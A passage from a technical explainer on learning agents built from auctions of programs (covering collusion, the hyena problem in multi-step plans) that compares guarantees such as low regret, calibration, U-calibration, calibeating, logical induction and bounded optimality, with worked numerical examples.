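Finally, advisers can collude. Suppose two advisers know of acts worth 0.6 and 0.5. If the first pays the second to stay out, the price falls from 0.5 to 0. The principal still gets the best act carried out, but she earns nothing from it. She can limit this loss by setting a minimum price equal to what she could earn without advice. When the bidders are programs, an agreement to bid low fails if the list contains a program that recommends the same option, promises what it will actually earn and has enough wealth to bid that much.

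### Plans that take several rounds

In the basic auction, the winner receives only the current round's reward. A bidder with a good three-step plan that earns its reward at the end would pay for the first two steps and get nothing back, and another bidder might then win the third step and collect the reward. *The Hyena problem in long-term planning* points out that even if the first bidder could afford all three steps, an outsider could ruin the plan by bidding slightly more for one essential step.

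One remedy is to let a bidder, or a group of bidders, buy a sequence of actions for a single sum. Oesterheld and colleagues similarly suggest that combinatorial auctions, where bidders can bid on packages, might make it possible to optimise across several decisions. Because the reward may arrive much later than the actions, the forum post also discusses selling the right to the reward on a particular day, provided that the agent takes certain actions first. The designer then has to decide whether the contract's owner must sell it if someone offers more than the owner paid.

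If the owner can refuse, a bidder that is rich at the start may keep its advantage. It can buy long sequences of actions for less than they are worth, then use the steady income to stop others from buying any. A poorer bidder with a better plan may never have enough wealth at one time to compete.

Forced sales create the problem that gives the post its name. Suppose action a leads to a coin toss on day 2 and a reward on day 3 of 15 for heads or 5 for tails. (These rewards aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1.) The action is worth 10 on average, so a sensible bidder should pay up to 10 for the contract. But another bidder, the "hyena", can wait for the toss, then offer slightly more than 10 if the coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The first bidder then gets about 10 for heads and 5 for tails, or 7.5 on average. If it bids only 7.5, an alternative action worth 8 will win, and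 the agent will get 2 less on average than it would from a.

Competition between hyenas could reduce this loss. If two of them see the coin and the first owner receives the winning bid, they may bid the price up to nearly 15 after heads, which makes the original contract worth about 10 again. This works only if at least two bidders know how the coin landed and have enough wealth to act on it.

The post also considers having the sensible bidder make its bids depend on the coin, but the bidder would then have to track many details that don't matter for the original choice. A separate prediction market could supply accurate beliefs to all the bidders, but it would have to reward predictions about things that matter for the agent's choices. If the designer links that market too closely to the auction, the original difficulty may return, and the agent may explore too little because nobody observes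 the results of the actions it doesn't take.

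## Regret, calibration and logical induction as alternative guarantees

Most of the older theory of learning compares the reward an agent received with the reward it could have received by doing something else. A boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA), however, never has to work out what reward an untaken option would have given.

### Low regret

Suppose an agent can follow any of N experts, each of which may be a person, a program or a fixed option. In each round, every expert has a loss between 0 and 1. The agent's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the smallest total loss of any expert. An agent has low regret if its average regret per round shrinks to zero as T grows, whatever the losses are.

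Following whichever expert has lost the least so far doesn't guarantee low regret. In *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning*, Chen and Vaughan (2010) give an example with two experts who lose 1/2 and 0 in the first round, then 0 and 1, then 1 and 0, and so on, alternating. From the second round on, the leader is always the expert who is about to lose 1. Over T rounds, the agent loses about T, while each expert loses only about T/2.

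The Weighted Majority algorithm is steadier. It gives an expert with total loss L a weight proportional to e^(−ηL) and follows each expert with a probability equal to its weight. The small number η sets how quickly the weights react to losses. If the designer picks η well, the expected regret over T rounds with N experts is at most 2√(T ln N). With ten experts, this bound is about 303 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.03 per round, and it falls to about 0.003 per round over a million rounds. In the alternating example, both weights stay close to one half, so the agent does about as well as either expert.

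This algorithm needs to see every expert's loss in every round, but a principal who books one headliner sees only one result. The Exp4 algorithm, which Auer and three co-authors published in 2002, works with that single result:

1. Each expert recommends an option.
2. The agent adds up the weights behind each option, gives every option a small extra chance, and draws one at random.
3. It divides the reward by the chance it had of drawing that option, and credits the result to every expert who recommended the option.

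The same division made traders honest in decision markets with random choice. Here it gives the agent an unbiased but noisy estimate of every expert's record. With K options, the regret grows roughly with √(T·K·ln N), so an agent with ten times as many options needs about ten times as many rounds to reach the same average regret.

Low regret can be impossible without random choice. In the self-referring offer, the agent chooses between a sure 1/2 and an option that pays 1 only if the agent's program takes the sure 1/2. A deterministic agent that takes the sure payment in a fraction q of the rounds earns q/2 on average. Always taking the sure payment would have earned 1/2, and always taking the other option would have earned q. Whatever q is, at least one of these would have earned at least 1/4 more per round than the agent did. If the agent tosses a fair coin, and the offer depends on a separate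 run of the program with its own toss, both options are worth 1/2 and the regret disappears. The agent still earns only 1/2 on average, the same as a BRIA, which takes the sure payment nearly every time.

### A prediction market as a learning algorithm

Chen and Vaughan show that the markets in the earlier sections already contain algorithms of this kind. In one form of scoring-rule market, the market maker trades a ticket for each outcome, which pays 1 if that outcome happens. The ticket's price rises as people buy it and falls as they sell. The learning algorithm matches each expert with an outcome and uses the price of that outcome's ticket as the expert's weight. When an expert incurs a loss ℓ, the algorithm updates the prices as if traders had sold εℓ tickets on that expert's outcome, where ε is a small number.

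The imaginary market maker buys these tickets at roughly the current prices, so over T rounds it pays out about ε times the algorithm's total loss. If outcome i then happened, the tickets would bring in ε times expert i's total loss. The difference between these amounts is the market maker's loss, and it is also ε times the algorithm's regret against expert i. If the market maker can never lose more than B, the regret is at most

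B/ε + εφT/2,

where φ limits how fast prices respond to trades, and the second term allows for price movements during each trade. The best choice of ε makes this √(2BφT). For the logarithmic rule with scale b, B is b·ln N and φ is 2/b. The scale cancels, leaving 2√(T ln N), and the prices are exactly the Weighted Majority weights.

The algorithm picks the weights that minimise the weighted average of the experts' past losses plus G/ε, where G is the convex curve from the first section. Without G, it would put all its weight on the leading expert and fall into the alternating trap. A more strongly curved G makes the weights steadier but raises the market maker's maximum loss.

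Chen and Vaughan suggest that this helps explain why prediction markets forecast well. But the bound holds for any sequence of trades, including foolish ones, so it can't show that prices are accurate unless the traders have relevant information.

### When low regret means low reward

Low regret and high reward can conflict when payments depend on how the agent chooses. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes the first of two options with probability p. The environment knows p but not the result of the random draw. The first option pays 1/4 + p/2, and the second always pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is therefore

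1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4.

Taking the second option for certain, with the payments held fixed, would have earned p²/4 more than this, which is the agent's regret.

| p | First option pays | Second option pays | Expected reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.5625 | 0.0625 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Reward and regret both rise with p. An agent that minimises its regret never takes the first option and earns 0.25, a third of the 0.75 it could have earned. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that a standard of rationality shouldn't require agents to do this, although they acknowledge that philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem. They also give a variant in which both options give the same reward. Every agent then has zero regret, so regret doesn't distinguish an agent that earns 0.75 from one that earns 0.25.

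A causal decision theorist would defend the second option in the original version, for the same reason they would take both boxes in the usual Newcomb's problem. The case for regret is much stronger when nobody predicts the agent. If the payments don't depend on p, lowering regret is the same as raising reward. A regret bound also gives the principal a figure for a finite number of rounds, such as the 303 above, whereas the BRIA criterion limits only the long-run average. And low regret protects an agent in matching pennies, where one BRIA could lose 90% of the rounds forever. Either "always heads" or "always tails" would win at least half the rounds against any sequence of choices, so an agent with low regret must win about half of them too.

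In the Prisoner's Dilemma, however, low regret rules out cooperation. With the payoffs used earlier, defecting earns 0.4 more if the other agent cooperates and 0.2 more if it defects. Two agents with low regret therefore defect in nearly every round and earn 0.2 each, although mutual cooperation would earn them 0.6 each.

Low regret also depends on the agent choosing randomly. Oesterheld and colleagues accept that a machine can nearly always randomise in practice, because predicting its choices would require knowing its code, its exact internal state and any outside noise it uses. But they can imagine agents that cannot randomise, and think a theory should cover them too.

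### Calibrated forecasts

A principal may want forecasts she can rely on for decisions she hasn't yet thought of. A forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which he says 30%, and likewise for every other probability he uses. His calibration error is the sum, over all the probabilities he uses, of the gap between the expected and actual number of rainy days. If he says 30% on 100 days and it rains on 40 of them, those days add 10 to his error.

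In 1998 Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can guarantee good calibration without knowing anything about the weather if he chooses his forecasts partly at random. Without randomness he can't guarantee this, because if it rained exactly when his forecast was below 0.5, every forecast would miss by at least 0.5. Random forecasts avoid this problem as long as the weather doesn't depend on the draw.

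In *Proper Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2026) prove that a forecaster is calibrated if and only if no user can do better in the long run by reinterpreting his forecasts, whatever decision she faces, as long as her possible gains and losses are limited. For example, if it rains on only 20% of the days for which he says 0.7, a user would do better to read his 0.7 as 0.2. To prove the result, they score the forecasts by the user's own results, as in the section on deriving a rule from a decision. Her regret from taking the forecasts at face value is then exactly the forecaster's calibration error under that rule, and it must shrink whenever his quadratic calibration error does.

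A forecaster can be calibrated without knowing much. Someone who says "30%" every day in a place where it rains on 30% of days is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help a user decide which days to hire a tent.

Calibration is also slow to achieve. As of 2023, the best known method guaranteed an error of order T^(2/3) over T days for every sequence of weather, and Qiao and Valiant had proved that no method could guarantee an error below order T^0.528. Ignoring constant factors, these errors are 10,000 and about 1,500 over a million days, compared with 1,000 for an error that grows with √T.

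### One guarantee for every user

A forecaster who scores well under one scoring rule may still harm some users. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which it rains on half the days. The forecaster always claims to be certain and is right 80% of the time, on both wet and dry days. His average squared error is 0.2, lower than the 0.25 he would get by saying 0.5 every day.

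Suppose a user must bet on rain or on dry weather each day. A bet on rain wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, while a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. She should therefore bet on rain whenever its chance is above 0.1. With a forecast of 0.5 every day, she always bets on rain and earns 0.4 on average. If she trusts the forecaster instead, she earns only 0.3, because each wrong forecast of dry weather loses her 0.9, as much as nine correct ones earn. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that no single bounded scoring rule can rule out this kind of harm.

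They therefore judge the forecaster by its U-calibration error, which is the largest regret of any user whose utilities lie between −1 and 1. A user's regret is how much more she would have earned by acting on the overall frequency of rain every day. The U-calibration error is at most four times the calibration error, so every calibrated forecaster also has low U-calibration error.

U-calibration is easier to achieve than calibration. Kleinberg and colleagues give a randomised method whose expected error grows as √T over T forecasts, which is the best possible rate even for a forecaster who knows the user's utility in advance. The error is also easy to check for a yes-or-no event. Every scoring rule for such an event is a mixture of single-threshold rules, so the regret at the worst threshold is at least half the regret of the worst-off user. With more than two outcomes, a forecaster can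 be well calibrated on each outcome separately and still leave some users with high regret.

A forecaster can meet one of the two standards and fail the other. Suppose it rains on half of 1,000 days. The forecaster says slightly more than 0.5 on each rainy day and slightly less on each dry day, and never uses the same number twice. Each number has only one outcome to compare it with, so his calibration error is about 500. Yet no user does worse than with a constant forecast of 0.5, because every forecast is slightly closer to the truth.

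A user who noticed the pattern in these forecasts could predict the weather perfectly. U-calibration doesn't count missing the pattern as regret, because it only compares a user who trusts the forecasts with someone who uses the overall frequency. Foster and Hart's guarantee does count it, because it compares her with someone who may reinterpret each forecast in any way.

### Beating another forecaster

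A forecaster can meet both standards without knowing anything about a particular day. Foster and Hart's idea of calibeating adds a comparison with a reference forecaster who may know more. Her quadratic penalty is the sum of a calibration part and a refinement part. She could remove the calibration part by replacing each forecast she gives with the frequency of rain on the days she gave it, and the refinement part would remain. A second forecaster calibeats her if his whole penalty is no larger than her refinement part.

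He can do this by listening to her forecast and then stating how often it rained on past days when she gave the same forecast. If she has eleven possible forecasts, his average penalty after 10,000 days exceeds the refinement part of hers by at most 0.022, on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2.

Foster and Hart ask whether these guarantees survive a change of scoring rule. Calibration does, for every bounded proper rule, but calibeating may not. They give a ten-day example:

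| Days | 1 | 2 | 3–5 | 6–8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | Rain | Dry | Dry | Rain | Rain | Dry |
| Reference forecast | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Second forecast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated. The second has the lower average squared error, 0.15 against 0.16, so he calibeats the first. But a user who must name the more likely outcome each day is right eight times with the first forecaster and only seven times with the second.

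The second forecaster has lost some of what the reference forecaster knew. He said 0.5 on each of days 3 to 8, although her forecast of 0.2 on days 3 to 5 pointed to dry weather and her forecast of 0.8 on days 6 to 8 pointed to rain. A user who saw both sets of forecasts could have worked out the weather on all ten days.

Complete calibeating rules this out by requiring the second forecaster to be calibrated within every combination of the two forecasts. Foster and Hart prove that the guarantee holds for every bounded proper scoring rule at once. Equivalently, no user can gain in the long run by reinterpreting the second forecaster's forecasts or by also consulting the reference forecaster.

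He can achieve it by running a separate calibration procedure for each forecast the reference forecaster might make, but this takes much more data. If he also has eleven possible forecasts, the guaranteed gap after 10,000 days is about 0.25 instead of 0.022.

The simpler method still works for scoring rules whose payments change smoothly with the forecast, but it can fail for a user with a sharp threshold. Suppose dry and rainy days alternate, starting with a dry one, and the reference forecaster always gives the same forecast. The past frequency of rain is then exactly 0.5 before each dry day and just below 0.5 before each rainy day. A user who expects rain whenever this frequency is at least 0.5 is wrong every day, just like the agent that followed the leading expert.

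### Logical induction

All these forecasters learn the outcome soon after each forecast. Garrabrant and four co-authors (2017) set a standard for forecasts of mathematical statements, whose proofs may arrive much later or never. Each day, a logical inductor puts a price between 0 and 1 on every statement in a formal language. One such statement is that a particular binary digit of π is 1. A ticket on a statement is worth 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A separate program keeps adding to a list of proved statements.

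A trader is a program that decides what to buy and sell each day, in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. We value its holdings in every way that is consistent with the statements proved so far, where consistency depends only on the rules for words like "and", "or" and "not". The trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The market's prices form a logical inductor if no trader exploits the market.

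Suppose the market kept pricing "this digit is 1" at 0.4 for later and later digits of π, and half of these digits were 1. A trader who bought a ticket on each one, waiting for earlier bets to settle where necessary, would gain 0.1 per ticket on average. A logical inductor's prices must therefore approach 0.5 if no efficient program can predict the digits better than chance. Similarly, if an efficient program can list provable statements, their prices approach 1, even if the proofs take far longer to find.

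Oesterheld and colleagues based their theory partly on this work. Like logical induction, their BRIA criterion protects against a class of limited programs and guarantees good behaviour only in the long run. But a logical inductor's prices also become consistent with one another, so that the prices of a statement and its negation approach a total of 1. The BRIA criterion concerns only estimated rewards, and Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could ensure this kind of consistency.

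An agent could use a logical inductor's prices to calculate each option's expected reward, and take the option with the highest. Garrabrant pointed out in 2017 that the prices of actions the agent doesn't take can stay wrong. Suppose option A would give a reward of 0.6 and option B gives 0.5, but the prices imply that A would give only 0.1. The agent takes B. As in a decision market, nobody profits from correcting the price of an option that the agent never takes, so the agent may keep choosing B forever.

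Betting on the sentence "if the agent takes A, it gets 0.6" doesn't help, because in ordinary logic an "if" sentence is true whenever its first part is false. When the agent takes B, both this sentence and "if the agent takes A, it gets 0.1" are true.

The agent could choose an option at random in, say, 1% of rounds, so that some bets on A would settle and traders could correct the price. Oesterheld and colleagues, like Garrabrant, don't want to make rationality depend on this. In their own theory, a hypothesis that recommends A and promises 0.59 is enough to stop the agent from rejecting it forever, because the reward would be at least that high in every test. Oesterheld and colleagues conjecture that one could also build a BRIA from a logical inductor that explores in a random-looking way.

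### Bounded optimality

Bounded optimality (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) is a standard for an agent's whole program rather than for what it learns. A program is boundedly optimal for a given machine, set of environments and measure of utility if no other program that the machine can run has a higher expected utility. Slow thinking counts against a program whenever delay reduces utility in those environments.

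This standard applies from the first decision. Under it, the sure payment is clearly the better choice in the self-referring offer, because a program that takes it earns 1/2 and one that takes the other option earns 0. In the Newcomb-type problem, the best program always takes the first option and earns 0.75.

The difficulty is finding the best program. Consider an agent who can either bet once on the 10¹⁰⁰-th digit of π or take a sure 0.6. No program does better than a very short one that outputs "bet" if the digit is 1, but the best program takes the 0.6 if the digit is 0. A designer who doesn't know the digit can't tell which program is best, so she is no better off than the agent was. She could choose the program with the highest expected utility given her own uncertainty, but then she needs a standard for her own beliefs.

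Oesterheld and colleagues point out that the designer may face the same paradoxes as the agent if someone predicts which program she will choose.

| Standard | Point of comparison | What it needs | When it applies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low regret | Best fixed expert | Payments defined for untaken options, and random choice | Average regret shrinks like 1/√T | Can lower reward if others predict the agent |
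| Calibration | Frequency of the event after each forecast | Random forecasts | Known methods had average error of order 1/T^(1/3) in 2023 | Uninformative forecasts can pass |
| U-calibration | Overall frequency, for every user | Random forecasts | Average error shrinks like 1/√T | Ignores better ways to read the forecasts |
| Complete calibeating | Best use of both forecasters' reports | A reference forecaster with a limited set of forecasts, and random forecasts | More slowly as the number of possible forecasts grows | May add nothing to what the reference forecaster knows |
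| Logical induction | Profits of every efficient trader | A growing list of proofs | Long run only | Prices for untaken options may stay wrong |
| Bounded optimality | Every program the machine can run | A designer who can find the best program | First decision | Finding that program may be as hard as the original problem |
| BRIA criterion | Promises that hold up in tests | Rewards that arrive on time, and mistakes the agent can survive | Long run only | Allows poor results in some games |
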